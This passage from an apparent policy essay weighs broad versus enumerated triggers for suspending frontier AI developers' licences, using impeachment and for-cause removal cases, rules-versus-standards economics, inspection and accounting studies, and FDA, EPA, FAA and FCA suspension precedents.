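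The court said a violation could be grave enough for removal because of the damage it did to the constitutional order, or because the president had betrayed the people's trust so badly that he could no longer be allowed to govern. Its examples included bribery, using the state to oppress citizens and rigging elections. The judges had limited a ground based on breaking the law by adding a test close to "serious abuse of trust".

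The court has since removed two presidents under this test:

- **Park Geun-hye, 2017.** She had let a private friend interfere in government and had used her office to press companies for money that benefited the friend. She then concealed it and did not cooperate with investigators. All eight sitting justices found a grave betrayal of the people's trust. They did not count her poor response to the sinking of the *Sewol* ferry, which killed 304 people, because they held that whether a president had performed her duties diligently was not a question for an impeachment court.
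- **Yoon Suk Yeol, 2025.** He had declared martial law in December 2024 without the emergency that the constitution requires, and had sent soldiers to the National Assembly. The eight sitting justices again agreed unanimously that he had gravely violated the constitution and betrayed the people's trust.

Three cases are not many, but the test separated them sensibly. Roh's violations were minor compared with corruption on Park's scale or Yoon's use of troops against the legislature. The court also gave reasons each time, so its later decisions could build on earlier ones. The Senate can rarely do this because it votes without a shared opinion. Park's case also shows that the trust test, like other grounds based on fault, did not cover the possibility that someone was simply bad at a job on which lives depended.

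But the threshold protects people only at the end of the case. Suspension begins with the Assembly's vote, before any judge has considered how serious the charge is. A simple majority of the Assembly is enough to suspend any official other than the president. The Assembly impeached Interior Minister Lee Sang-min in February 2023 over a crowd crush in Seoul that killed 159 people. He was suspended for 167 days before the court unanimously rejected the case. Lee Jin-sook, the head of the broadcasting regulator, lost her powers two days after taking office in 2024 and regained them almost six months later, when the justices split four to four. Han Duck-soo, who became acting president after Yoon's impeachment, was suspended for 87 days before the court reinstated him.

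Madison described this danger when he opposed suspending a president before trial. A legislature that expects to lose in court can still suspend an official for months. An AI law could repeat the problem if it required serious misconduct to revoke a licence but only an accusation to suspend one. The gravity threshold, or at least a quick preliminary check of it, has to apply when the suspension starts.

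### "For cause" and the case of Lisa Cook

American laws that protect officials from dismissal are in one way a closer comparison with a power to suspend AI systems, because one person, the president, decides. Congress has often allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance", a short list in which each item still calls for judgment. The Federal Reserve Act instead gives central bank governors fourteen-year terms "unless sooner removed for cause by the President", and does not define "cause".

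Lists have not always protected officials. In *Reagan v. United States* (1901), a law allowed certain court officers to be removed only for "causes prescribed by law", but Congress had never prescribed any. The Supreme Court held that it could not review an officer's dismissal. In *Shurtleff v. United States* (1903), it held that a law naming inefficiency, neglect of duty and malfeasance did not stop the president from dismissing a customs official for another reason. The official had no fixed term, and the Court would not assume that Congress meant to give him the post for life. Drafters who want a list to be exhaustive therefore need to say so expressly.

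The meaning of the bare phrase "for cause" came into dispute in August 2025, when Trump tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve. He alleged that in 2021, before she joined its board, she had claimed two homes as her principal residence to get better mortgage terms. Trump (2025) wrote in *Letter to Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook Notifying Her of Her Dismissal* that the act let him remove her "at my discretion, for cause", although the words "at my discretion" are not in the provision. Cook denied fraud and sued, and a federal court ordered that she stay in office while the case continued.

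On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court voted 5–4 in *Trump v. Cook* not to lift that order. The government had argued that the president alone decides what counts as cause, but conceded that courts could intervene if he gave no cause. Chief Justice John Roberts answered that judges could not tell whether a president had identified a cause without first interpreting the word. The president chooses whether to remove a governor, but courts decide the limits of that power, even if they review his decision deferentially.

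The two sides also disagreed about how serious a cause has to be. The government argued that any concern about a governor's "conduct, ability, fitness, or competence" was enough, as long as it was more than a policy disagreement. Cook argued that "cause" was shorthand for the grounds in other statutes of the time: inefficiency, neglect of duty, malfeasance and being ineligible for the post. Her reading would exclude her alleged private conduct before taking office, which could justify dismissal under the government's reading.

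Roberts found the government's test too lenient and Cook's too stringent. He called for a "substantial threshold" that depends on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. The main question was whether the misconduct showed that the governor was unfit for the post or was an excuse to install a "more congenial" replacement. Installing such a replacement is roughly what Senator Giles had thought impeachment was for. Roberts did not fully define "cause" and accepted that "some close calls are inevitable".

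Like the South Korean judges, the majority read a requirement of seriousness into a text that did not state one. But Roberts based the requirement on the Federal Reserve's special history and its need to be independent of politics, so a court might not give an AI company the same protection. Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting, thought the act required "nothing more than what the plain meaning suggests—a cause" (quoted in Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors*, 2026). Four justices would have let the dismissal take effect, though not all for Thomas's reason.

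Cook won on procedural grounds. The majority held that an official with a fixed term and protection from dismissal must receive notice and a chance to respond before being removed, whether the statute lists specific causes or says only "for cause". She was entitled to some explanation of the evidence, a way to answer it and a deadline for her answer. The exchange could be entirely in writing, but Trump's social media post that "Cook must resign, now!!!" did not meet these requirements.

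The ruling left Trump free to try again. A White House letter of August 5, 2026 gave Cook 21 days to respond, according to Central Banking's *Trump renews push to sack Fed governor Lisa Cook*. In it, the White House argued that even if she had committed no felony, she appeared to have shown "gross negligence" that called her trustworthiness as a regulator into question, WNYC's *Trump renews push to fire Fed Governor Lisa Cook* reported. In October Trump set up a "committee of inquiry", as President William Howard Taft had done before dismissing two customs officials. The committee would hold its hearing in private and publish a transcript, according to *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook in latest effort* (Rugaber, 2026).

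At a hearing now set for December 14, the committee's three members are to decide whether there is cause to dismiss Cook, according to Raw Story's *Trump sics ‘committee of inquiry’ on Lisa Cook after Supreme Court blocks* (2026). Her lawyers called the committee "demonstrably biased", PBS News' *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up* (2026) reported. Cook says the allegations are a pretext for removing her over interest rates. The president both accused her and created the committee that will judge her, so the courts remain the only independent check.

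For most other agencies, the wording no longer restrains the president. On the same day as the Cook decision, the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress could not limit the president's power to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission, whom the law had protected with the longer formula. The Congressional Research Service describes the Federal Reserve as the only exception so far to the rule that presidents can dismiss senior executive officers at will. The head of a new AI regulator would probably fall under that rule. A president who wanted to punish or protect a developer could then pressure the official deciding whether the developer had committed "a serious abuse of trust".

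Cook has kept her post for more than fifteen months while lawyers argue about what "cause" means. A developer would be worse off under the *AI Kill Switch Act*, which keeps an order in force while the company asks the Secretary to reconsider. That makes sense when a system may be dangerous, but if the ground for the order were as unsettled as "cause", the company could lose months of business before a court decided what the ground meant.

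## When does a general ground work better than a list?

A general ground tends to work better than a list when suspensions are rare and the cases differ widely, because a list then takes a lot of work to write and still misses dangerous systems. A general ground works worse when officials would often misapply it and companies could not get the mistakes reversed quickly. The dispute over whether President Trump had "cause" to dismiss Lisa Cook shows how much work it can take to apply one broad word, though writing a good list also takes a lot of work.

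### What it costs to write a trigger and apply it

Ehrlich and Posner (1974), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking*, analyzed the costs and benefits of legal drafting. The law professor Colin Diver later adapted their categories to government agencies' rules. His main example in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983) is a regulator deciding when airline pilots must stop flying.

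American pilots at the time had to stop flying at 60. This rule is easy to apply, but it grounds many safe pilots and may let some dangerous younger ones keep flying. The regulator could instead ban anyone who poses "an unreasonable risk of an accident", which is closer to its aim but which people will interpret differently. Or it could publish long tables that combine factors such as age, experience, blood pressure and eyesight. The tables might sort pilots accurately, but they would be hard to use. Diver doubted that any wording could avoid these trade-offs. For example, if the regulator keeps the age limit but makes exceptions for fit sixty-year-olds, it has to define "fit", and handling the requests may cost as much as judging each pilot's risk.

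Kaplow emphasized when a law's content is worked out. Lawmakers who write a rule do this once, before anyone acts. With a standard, someone has to do it after a case arises and repeat much of the work for the next case. He separated this from how detailed a law is. A list can be crude or elaborate, and so can an official's reasoning when applying a general ground.

It follows that a list pays when there are many similar cases. Let F be the cost of writing a trigger and a the cost of applying it to one case. After n cases, the total cost is F + na. The list and the general ground cost the same when the number of cases reaches

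`n* = (F_list − F_general) / (a_general − a_list)`

Suppose a list costs $6 million to write and $0.1 million to apply to each case, while a general ground costs $1 million to write and $0.6 million to apply to each case. The list costs $5 million more to write but saves $0.5 million per case, so the two cost the same at ten cases. With four cases, the general ground costs $3.4 million in total and the list $6.4 million. With thirty, the general ground costs $19 million and the list $9 million.

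If each revision of the list costs $3 million, it raises the break-even number by six cases. A legislature that revised its list four times in five years would need 34 cases in that period before the list became cheaper than a general ground. Few companies develop frontier models, so a regulator might not see that many serious cases in five years.

But n should also include the times companies apply the trigger to themselves, for instance when a developer asks its lawyers whether releasing a model might get its licence suspended. Ten companies asking once a quarter would add 200 questions in five years. Each costs much less than a contested suspension, but together they could make a list worthwhile even if the regulator almost never suspends anyone. However, a general ground can become cheaper to apply as precedents build up.

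Diver expected the best wording to vary with the type of law. Policymakers tend to write vaguer standards for granting licences than for prohibiting conduct, and he thought there were good reasons for this. A licensing decision is mainly a prediction about how someone will behave, and it often depends on many facts. He made an exception for licences that officials issue in huge numbers, such as driving licences. Licensing frontier developers involves few decisions, with a lot at stake in each, which supports a general ground. However, Diver also noted that losing a licensed business can be very costly to its owner.

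He wanted clear wording for violations that are easy to hide, such as the unsafe transport of hazardous chemicals, because people comply more when they know what the law requires and expect it to be enforceable. Concealing a dangerous test result is a similar violation. He also thought that rules about sanctions could be looser than rules defining violations, since fewer officials apply them, and only after finding a violation. For AI, this suggests telling developers precisely what they must test and report, while giving the regulator more room to judge which failures deserve a suspension.

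Diver also argues that a vague formula becomes more attractive as more people have to agree on a text and as their values differ more. Many laws contain general grounds, but this is weak evidence that they work well, because a legislature might choose "serious abuse of trust" when its members cannot agree on a list.

### What mistakes cost

Writing and applying a trigger for suspension may cost a few million dollars, but failing to suspend a dangerous system or shutting down a harmless one could cost far more. Diver observed that precise wording may replace officials' mistakes in applying a law with drafters' mistakes in specifying what it covers.

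A simple model compares the two kinds of mistake. Suppose that h dangerous cases come up and a share g of them falls outside the list. Each missed suspension causes a loss of L, so the list causes an expected loss of hgL. Under a general ground the regulator can suspend in all of those cases. But it also looks at m harmless cases, and in each there is a chance w that it wrongly suspends, causing a loss of W. The expected loss is then mwW. The general ground is better if

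`h × g × L > m × w × W`

The values below are invented, and cover ten years.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Dangerous cases (h) | 5 |
| Share of them outside the list (g) | 20% |
| Loss from each missed suspension (L) | $1 billion |
| Harmless cases that the regulator considers (m) | 100 |
| Chance of a wrongful suspension in each (w) | 4% |
| Loss from each wrongful suspension (W) | $200 million |

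With the list, the regulator misses one dangerous case, which costs $1 billion. With the general ground, it wrongly suspends four harmless systems, which costs $800 million, so the general ground is better by $200 million. But if w is 6% instead of 4%, there are six wrongful suspensions, which cost $1.2 billion, and the list is better. The two are equal at 5%. Adding the earlier costs of writing and applying the triggers would favour the list by about $48 million over the 105 cases, too little to change the result at 4% or 6%.

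Nobody can currently estimate an AI regulator's error rate to within two percentage points, so we can't use the model to choose a clause, but we can use it to see what would affect the choice. Suppose a company can get a wrongful suspension lifted within days, which cuts the loss from each one to $20 million. The general ground is then better unless the regulator wrongly suspends more than half of the harmless systems it considers. Quick review therefore makes a general ground much more attractive, provided reviewers do not also lift many justified suspensions.

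The model assumes that a list never causes a wrongful suspension and that a general ground never causes a missed one. Neither is true of the specimen clauses. The list (Clause B) covers trivial false statements, and the general ground (Clause A) misses dangerous models from honest developers. A fairer comparison would use the differences between the two clauses' rates of wrongful and missed suspensions. The share of dangerous cases outside the list also isn't fixed, and it probably grows as the technology moves away from what the drafters knew.

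An average loss can hide a small chance of catastrophe. If one missed suspension in a thousand led to a loss of $1 trillion, that alone would add $1 billion to the average and double L in the example. The choice between the clauses could then depend on a probability that nobody knows how to measure.

The model also leaves out how people respond to the wording. A developer that has read the list can see how close it may come to a violation without risking suspension, while a vague ground may lead a cautious company to hold back a harmless product. The model also assumes that wrongful suspensions are honest mistakes. An official who wants to punish a company for political reasons will find "serious abuse of trust" easier to use than a specific violation, such as a false statement, that someone has to prove. That kind of suspension does more damage than one company's lost sales, because other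 companies learn to stay on good terms with the official.

### Who should fill the gaps?

In *Incomplete Law*, Pistor and Xu (2003) assume that lawmakers cannot foresee and clearly describe every harmful act. A law can be incomplete because its wording is open-ended, like Clause A, or because it names particular acts and leaves out others that do similar harm, like Clause B. Either way, someone has to decide what the law means in cases its drafters did not settle. Pistor and Xu call the authority to do this "residual lawmaking power" and ask who should hold it.

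One of their examples is the theft of electricity. In the late nineteenth century, some people in Germany connected their homes to the power lines without paying. The law defined theft as taking an asset that belonged to someone else, which had been clear enough for ordinary property. Germany's highest court decided that electricity was not such an asset and acquitted them. It held that convicting by analogy would violate the principle that there can be no punishment without a law. In 1900 the legislature added a separate offence of taking electricity. New York later chose broader wording, "theft of services", which also covers riding public transport without a ticket. In England, a court in the 1990s refused to extend the case law on stealing electricity to people who had fraudulently used telephone lines.

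A list of triggers for suspending AI systems could fail in the same way. The German court's reason for reading the law narrowly applies less strongly here, because a suspension is not a criminal punishment. But if a problem isn't on the list, the regulator would still have to wait for the legislature to add it, and the system could stay in use in the meantime.

Pistor and Xu think regulators should fill the gaps only in some cases. They prefer legislatures when the harmful acts can be described in standard terms and it would be unfair to make new rules after the fact, as in criminal law. They prefer courts when the acts vary too much for that and change is slow enough for case law to keep up. They prefer regulators when change is too fast for legislatures and courts would act too late, particularly if the harm could spread to many people.

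The evidence comes mostly from finance. English courts had long held people liable for harmful deeds but hesitated to hold them liable for careless statements to investors. Parliament made company directors liable for such statements in 1890, but new kinds of fraud still outpaced Parliament and the courts. Stock exchanges, and later public regulators, took over much of the work by requiring companies to disclose information and checking that they did. By contrast, American legislatures have mostly left courts to decide when directors betray their duty to shareholders. Directors' decisions are too varied to list, and the harm usually stays within one company.

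Frontier AI has features of both. Its dangers can spread well beyond one company, as financial fraud can, but misconduct may be as hard to list in advance as a director's betrayal of shareholders. The theory therefore supports each approach in part. I would put more weight on the spread of harm, because courts mostly act after the damage, and a suspension is useful only before or during it. That favours giving a regulator a fairly open power and having a court review its decisions afterwards. But Pistor and Xu deliberately set aside corruption and the possibility that an industry captures its regulator, so their argument covers only officials who use such a power in good faith.

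### Starting with principles

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) applies similar reasoning to frontier AI. A regulator could set a principle, such as requiring frontier systems to be "safe and secure", or a specific rule, such as requiring developers to test them for dangerous capabilities by a set procedure. Specific rules give companies more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. The paper recommends starting mostly with principles and moving towards rules as knowledge improves. Regulators and outside experts would have to watch closely how companies follow the principles, and governments would urgently need to build up their regulators' expertise.

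This advice fits the cost model. At first there are few cases and nobody knows what a good list would contain. Writing rules becomes worthwhile once there are more cases and some of them resemble each other. If suspensions are rare, though, the regulator may have to learn mostly from incidents that didn't lead to suspension.

Schuett and colleagues were mainly discussing what developers must do to be safe, which differs from the question of when a regulator may stop them. They list seven assumptions behind their advice and say that a more rule-based approach might be better if these are wrong. The assumptions carry over to suspension unevenly:

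- **The risks are poorly understood and change quickly, and many safety practices are new.** This supports a general ground for suspension as much as it supports broad safety duties.
- **Developers are best placed to invent safety practices.** This is a reason to let companies choose how to meet a broad duty. It has little to do with suspension, which is the regulator's decision.
- **Developers' incentives differ from the public interest.** This is a reason to have a suspension power but does not favour either wording.
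- **Regulators have limited expertise and information.** A regulator that can't write a good list may also misjudge individual cases, so this could count against a general ground.
- **Regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at setting detailed rules.** If true, this is a good argument for a general ground.
- **Developers can cope with uncertainty about the rules.** That is plausible when uncertainty means paying for legal advice. It is less plausible when it means that a company could suddenly lose its main product.

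The point about expertise seems the most important. In their proposal, close oversight and a skilled staff keep the error rate low. If a legislature adopted the broad wording but funded neither, there would be more wrongful suspensions and probably more cases where a system should have been suspended but wasn't.

### Do officials apply broad standards less consistently?

The case for a list rests partly on the assumption that officials will apply it more consistently. If two regulators would reach different decisions about the same company under Clause A, at least one of them is wrong, but both could be wrong even if they agree. As Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995) point out in *The Politics of Legalism*, a 12-inch ruler that is really 13 inches long gives the same wrong answer every time.

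John and Valerie Braithwaite compared nursing-home inspections in Australia and the United States. In 1987 Australia introduced 31 broad standards, covering such things as residents' dignity and a "homelike environment". Critics called them motherhood statements. The Braithwaites agreed at first and were rather embarrassed to describe the standards to American regulators. They found it "inconceivable" that inspectors could rate privacy and dignity reliably.

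To find out, they sent an experienced nurse into a sample of 50 homes at the same time as the government's team of two or three inspectors. The nurse and the team were not allowed to discuss the standards during the visit. Each then rated the home on every standard as "met", "action required" or "urgent action required". The reliability of the total scores was 0.93, where 1 would be perfect, and rose to 0.96 after they compared notes. Even on the homelike environment, they gave the same rating in 88% of homes before comparing notes and 94% afterwards.

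American inspectors had much more precise instructions and agreed much less. By 1986 there were more than 500 federal standards, and state rules brought the total to over a thousand for most inspectors. In a study of 20 Wisconsin homes, state and federal teams recorded 437 violations but agreed on only 8%. The federal team usually came about a month later, which might explain some of the difference. But in Tennessee the second team came a day later and cited only 25% of the regulations that the first team had cited. The best American result was 58%, in a study where both teams visited at the same time.

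These figures are not directly comparable with the Australian ones, because the American percentages cover only violations. They leave out the many standards that both teams thought a home had met, which would have made agreement look much higher. Still, the Australian result does not seem to come from standards that were easy to pass. Twelve of the 31 standards had pass rates below half, and the nurse and the team agreed about failures as often as about passes.

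Braithwaite and Braithwaite watched more than a hundred inspections in the two countries and concluded that the Americans had too many rules. Nobody could remember a thousand regulations, so inspectors formed a general impression of what was wrong and then looked for a regulation to cite. One inspector said they used about 10% of the rules repeatedly and most of the others never. Another team found such serious problems with a home's food that it had no time to check them properly. It marked every dietary standard as met and arranged for a dietician to visit two weeks later. The dietician failed the home on many of those standards.

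The long list also gave inspectors more discretion. They could cite the same problem as a repeat violation, under a rule the home had broken before, or under a minor rule with no real consequences. A regulator with a long list of AI triggers could likewise decide to suspend a company and then search for a violation.

That does not show that Clause B would be inconsistent, because a regulator can easily remember five items. The greater danger is that the list would grow. American nursing-home standards multiplied because companies, consumer groups, lawyers and legislators kept asking for more precise wording, each for their own reasons. Legislators could do the same with AI rules after every new incident.

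The Australian success also depended on conditions that an AI regulator may lack. Inspectors used the standards all the time and discussed each one as a team. About 93% of the country's directors of nursing had taken a course on them. The industry had helped negotiate the standards and rarely went to court. The Braithwaites suspected that inspectors from different states would agree less, which suggests that shared training mattered as much as the wording. An AI regulator that suspends a system once every few years would have little practice and would often face a company with a strong reason to fight the decision.

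### How companies read vague wording

A trigger also has to guide developers, who will read it with their own interests in mind. Feldman and Harel (2008), in *Social norms, self-interest and ambiguity of legal norms*, tested how people respond to rules and standards. The two kinds of wording had similar effects on compliance when participants knew nothing about how others behaved, but different effects once participants learned about social norms. Learning that others broke the law had a much stronger influence than learning that others obeyed it. A second study found a similar relationship between legal ambiguity and self-interest. AI developers watch their competitors closely and have a lot of money at stake, so they resemble the participants whose behaviour depended on the wording. But the experiments studied people deciding whether to obey a law, so they give no direct evidence about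 how consistently a regulator would enforce one.

Accounting is a closer parallel, because companies apply accounting standards to themselves and have an incentive to look good. *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards* (Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis, 2011) reports two experiments in which chief financial officers made reporting decisions under a more precise or a less precise standard. Under the less precise standard, the officers agreed with each other more and were less likely to report in a way that flattered the company.

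A possible reason is that people can see exactly how to avoid a precise threshold. Suppose a company must treat a lease as debt if it lasts at least 75% of the asset's useful life. A finance officer who wants to keep the debt off the books can ask for a lease of 74%. If the test is instead whether the lease is really a purchase, the officer has to defend a judgment that it isn't. Under the last item of Clause B, harm above a stated amount, a developer might similarly divide one large incident into several small ones, each below the limit.

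But the effect depends on what people stand to gain. *Standard Precision and Aggressive Financial Reporting* describes an experiment in which 135 experienced preparers of financial statements, more than half of them chief financial officers, decided how to classify a lease. When their incentives rewarded long-term company performance, the precise standard led to less aggressive reporting than the vague one. Agoglia and colleagues had also found that a strong audit committee, the part of a company's board that oversees its accounts, restrained officers who were applying a precise standard. An AI developer under pressure to release a model before its competitors is probably more like a manager with short-term incentives.

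Evidence from real companies suggests that the wording matters less than the experiments imply. *The standard-setters' toolkit* examined retail and transport companies in Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States during a period when Australia and the UK switched to international accounting standards. Neither removing numerical thresholds nor telling accountants to apply a principle made companies materially more likely to treat leases as purchases on their books. Habits, auditors and existing contracts may have kept their accounting much the same. Replacing a list of violations with a general ground for suspension might likewise have little effect on developers' behaviour if their supervision otherwise stays the same.

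### Can language models apply vague wording consistently?

A regulator could use language models to help sort incident reports or check a decision against earlier ones. Several recent experiments have tested how these models apply written law and principles, with mixed results.

*Silicon Formalism (2026)* repeated an experiment by Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann, using GPT instead of human judges. Participants had to decide which state's law governed a case, applying either a rule or a more flexible standard. GPT followed the law in every case under both. The judges followed it somewhat more often under the rule, but the difference was not statistically significant. Vague wording did not lead to more mistakes, at least for this model. But the legal question in the experiment had an answer that the researchers could mark as correct, and many disputes about a "serious abuse of trust" would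 not have one.

Different models can disagree even if each is consistent with itself. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence (2025)* had five models judge whether behaviour complied with 56 rules from a "constitution", a document that sets out how an AI system should act. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the scenarios. Most models tended to read the rules broadly, but they read some narrowly. Newer models may agree more, but a regulator that relied on a single model would get consistent decisions partly because it wouldn't see where other models disagreed.

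Models can also take account of a rule's purpose, which Lon Fuller thought essential to applying it. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules by Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' judgments about whether someone had broken a rule depended on both its text and its purpose, much as human judgments do. Changing the models' instructions and the answer scale shifted the results, but the pattern remained. Even a modest shift could matter for a suspension, because the lawyers for a company whose licence is at stake will want to know whether a slightly different prompt would have changed the answer from the regulator's model.

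Language models may be more useful for testing a trigger before it becomes law. Diver suggested giving hypothetical cases to a random sample of a rule's intended audience. The share who agreed with each other would measure how clear the wording is, and the share who gave the answer the drafters wanted would measure how well it serves its purpose. He considered this an expensive and imperfect substitute for the qualities he cared about. With language models, drafters could cheaply run thousands of invented incidents through Clause A and Clause B, pick out those on which the models disagree, and give only those to a panel of regulators and company lawyers. The panel's disagreements would give legislators at least a rough idea of w, the error rate on which the choice between the two clauses can depend.

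## How have other safety regulators worded the power, and how often have they used it?

Regulators of drugs, pesticides, aircraft and financial firms can act immediately on a general ground. The American ones have rarely used these powers against a whole product, and in the best-known cases they acted late. Britain's financial regulator has a more loosely worded power and uses it more often. These regulators' record shows how officials behave when they have a broadly worded power, but it can't supply an error rate for an AI regulator, because nobody has counted the dangerous products they left alone.

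| Power | Wording of the trigger | Fault or hazard | Speed | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US drug approvals | "an imminent hazard to the public health" | hazard | immediate | expedited hearing afterwards, then the courts |
| US pesticides, emergency suspension | an "imminent hazard", and an emergency that leaves no time for a hearing | hazard | immediate, but lapses after 90 days unless the agency moves to cancel | expedited hearing afterwards; a federal court at once |
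| US aircraft | an emergency "related to safety in air commerce" that requires immediate action | hazard | immediate, without notice | federal appeals court, within 60 days |
| UK financial firms | the firm fails, or is likely to fail, the conditions of its licence, or action is "desirable" to advance the regulator's objectives | either | immediate if the regulator reasonably considers it necessary | the firm's objections to the regulator, then a tribunal |

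### Drugs

American drug law lists specific grounds for permanently withdrawing a drug's approval but sets a general one for temporarily suspending it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can withdraw an approval only on the listed grounds, after a hearing. In the amended text of U.S. Congress' *P.L. 75–717* (1938), these include a lack of substantial evidence that the drug works, a failure to file patent information on time, and an untrue statement of a material fact in the application. To suspend an approval immediately, the Secretary of Health and Human Services needs to find only "an imminent hazard to the public health".

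The first drug suspended was phenformin, which controlled blood sugar in diabetics. It could also cause lactic acidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that killed about half the patients who developed it. In October 1976 an FDA advisory committee unanimously recommended taking phenformin off the market. A consumer organisation, the Health Research Group, petitioned for a suspension the following April, and the FDA held a public hearing in May. On July 25, 1977, the Secretary suspended the approvals and gave doctors and patients 90 days to change treatments.

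FDA staff had estimated that phenformin was killing between four and 60 people a month, and that the ordinary withdrawal process could take another six to twelve months. If that rate held for the nine months between the committee's recommendation and the Secretary's action, between 36 and 540 people died in that time. The FDA maintained that it learned the size of the risk only when it re-examined the data after the May hearing, so some of the delay may have been unavoidable. Sidney Wolfe, who directed the group that petitioned, gave more credit to outside pressure, saying in *Testimony Advising the FDA to Withdraw Troglitazone (Rezulin)* that the ban followed a lawsuit against the agency.

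Seven doctors and six patients sued to keep the drug, arguing that a hazard could not be imminent when much of the evidence had been available for years. Judge Howard Corcoran, in *Memorandum and Order*, accepted that a hazard was imminent if serious harm was substantially likely before the ordinary procedure could finish, and rejected the idea that "imminent" meant a crisis. On this reading, more dangers count as imminent when the ordinary procedure is slower.

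The Secretary had also turned the two words into five questions:

- How severe is the harm that the drug could do during the ordinary process?
- How likely is that harm?
- What would sudden removal do to the patients who are taking it?
- Is the drug likely to lose its approval in the end?
- Could anything else protect the public?

Corcoran found these criteria proper and deferred to the Secretary's judgment on the facts. The FDA set its own criteria in a regulation, which it twice proposed to revoke. It kept them because "imminent hazard" appears in several parts of drug law and people still needed guidance on what it meant, as The Tan Sheet's *FDA "imminent hazard" criteria* reported. A general ground can thus gain a fairly definite meaning even if officials almost never use it.

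Phenformin appears to be the only drug suspended under this clause. One reason is that the Secretary must personally decide to suspend an approval, but can delegate the power to withdraw one, according to FDA's *Federal Defendants' Supplemental Brief* (2026), filed in a lawsuit over the abortion pill mifepristone. The brief adds that the FDA often gets quick results by asking companies to withdraw a drug voluntarily. In April 2020, for instance, it asked every manufacturer of the heartburn drug ranitidine to do so. The number of formal suspensions therefore understates how often the FDA gets dangerous drugs off the market, though companies may agree partly because they know the formal power exists.

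A different rule for vaccines lets FDA officials suspend a licence if they reasonably believe that a ground for revoking it exists and endangers health. The FDA used it on August 22, 2025 against Ixchiq, a vaccine for the mosquito-borne disease chikungunya, after reports that the vaccine had caused an illness like chikungunya. The head of the FDA's vaccine centre made the decision one day after the manufacturer "did not indicate intent to voluntarily suspend distribution", according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Vaccine Suspension* (2025). The firm called suspensions rare and thought this one might signal that the FDA would use the power more freely.

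### Pesticides

The pesticide law defines an imminent hazard as a situation in which using a pesticide during the time needed to cancel its registration would be likely to cause "unreasonable adverse effects", meaning that the risks outweigh the benefits. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) normally has to offer a hearing before suspending a product on this ground. It can skip the hearing in an emergency, a term the law does not define.

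On August 6, 2024, the EPA suspended every product containing DCPA, a weedkiller that farmers used on crops such as broccoli and onions. It was the agency's first emergency action of this kind in almost 40 years (EPA, 2024). The suspension order (Federal Register, 2024) cites a rat study in which a daily dose of 1 milligram per kilogram of body weight disturbed the thyroid hormones of fetuses, while ten times as much had no such effect on their mothers. The EPA estimated that some farm workers absorbed up to 2.42 milligrams. Pregnant women could be exposed without noticing anything wrong, and their children could have lower intelligence and impaired movement for life.

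The manufacturer, AMVAC, had stopped selling its remaining farm product in April 2024, but farmers still had supplies, and the EPA could not enforce the company's promise to stop sales. The EPA estimated that a cancellation hearing would take at least 18 months. It also had to consider the growers of bok choy, kale and other speciality crops, who had few alternatives to DCPA. It concluded that no practical restriction would make the weedkiller safe enough to use while a hearing went on. The company soon dropped its opposition, and the EPA cancelled the registrations that October.

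Under the pesticide law, the company has to show that its product should stay registered. This requirement did not lead to quick action, because the company also controlled the evidence. The EPA had ordered the thyroid study in 2013, but by April 2022 AMVAC had delivered only a preliminary report. The EPA then gave notice that it would suspend the basic DCPA product on a separate and much more specific ground, failure to supply required data. The full study arrived four months later.

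This is an argument for giving an AI law both kinds of trigger. The specific one required no proof of danger and seems to have forced the company to produce the evidence. The general one then let the EPA act on that evidence. But regulators can hesitate under either wording. The EPA waited nine years before it threatened to use the specific trigger, and after receiving the study it waited two more years before using the general one.

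### Aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can issue orders immediately, without notice, when it is "of the opinion" that an air safety emergency requires immediate action. The statute does not define an emergency or require any particular amount of evidence.

A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and another crashed in Ethiopia on March 10, 2019, killing 157. The FAA at first reaffirmed that the aircraft was safe. On March 13 it reversed its position and issued its *Emergency Order of Prohibition* (2019), which barred American airlines from flying the two 737 MAX models. AVweb's *U.S. Grounds 737 MAX* reported that Boeing itself recommended the suspension and that at least 42 countries, besides the members of the European aviation agency, had already grounded the aircraft.

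In *CAN 2019 05* (2019), the FAA told foreign regulators that investigators had found new information that day about similarities between the crashes. The FAA was therefore waiting for evidence of a common cause. The wording did not require this, since two crashes of a new aircraft within five months could have supported an opinion that there was an emergency, and other regulators acted on less evidence. The FAA lifted the order in November 2020, after a 20-month review of the flight control system, so the grounding was not an overreaction.

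According to Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019), the FAA had last grounded a new type of aircraft in 2013, when batteries caught fire on the Boeing 787. The FAA acted faster in January 2024 than it had in 2019, grounding 171 aircraft the day after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight, although nobody had died. It used a different power, which requires finding an "unsafe condition", but that is not obviously easier to establish than an "emergency". The agency's experience in 2019 more likely explains the faster response.

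### Financial firms in the United Kingdom

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises about 42,000 firms. Under section 55L of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, it can impose requirements on a firm on its own initiative, including an order to stop all regulated business. It may do this if the firm appears to be failing, or likely to fail, the conditions for holding a licence, which include being fit and proper and open to effective supervision. It may also impose them if the firm has not used its licence for a year, or if doing so is "desirable" to advance one of the FCA's objectives, such as protecting consumers.

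In June 2021 the FCA barred Binance Markets Limited, a British company in the group that ran the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, from carrying on any regulated business without the FCA's consent. The FCA had asked the company how the wider group worked and what it sold, and regarded some of the answers as a refusal to supply information. It concluded that the company was "not capable of being effectively supervised". It did not have to show that the company had lied or that any customer had lost money. A similar ground would suit an AI developer that will not let a regulator see how it runs its models. But the order had little practical effect, because the British company was not doing any regulated business and customers could still reach the group's main website from the UK.

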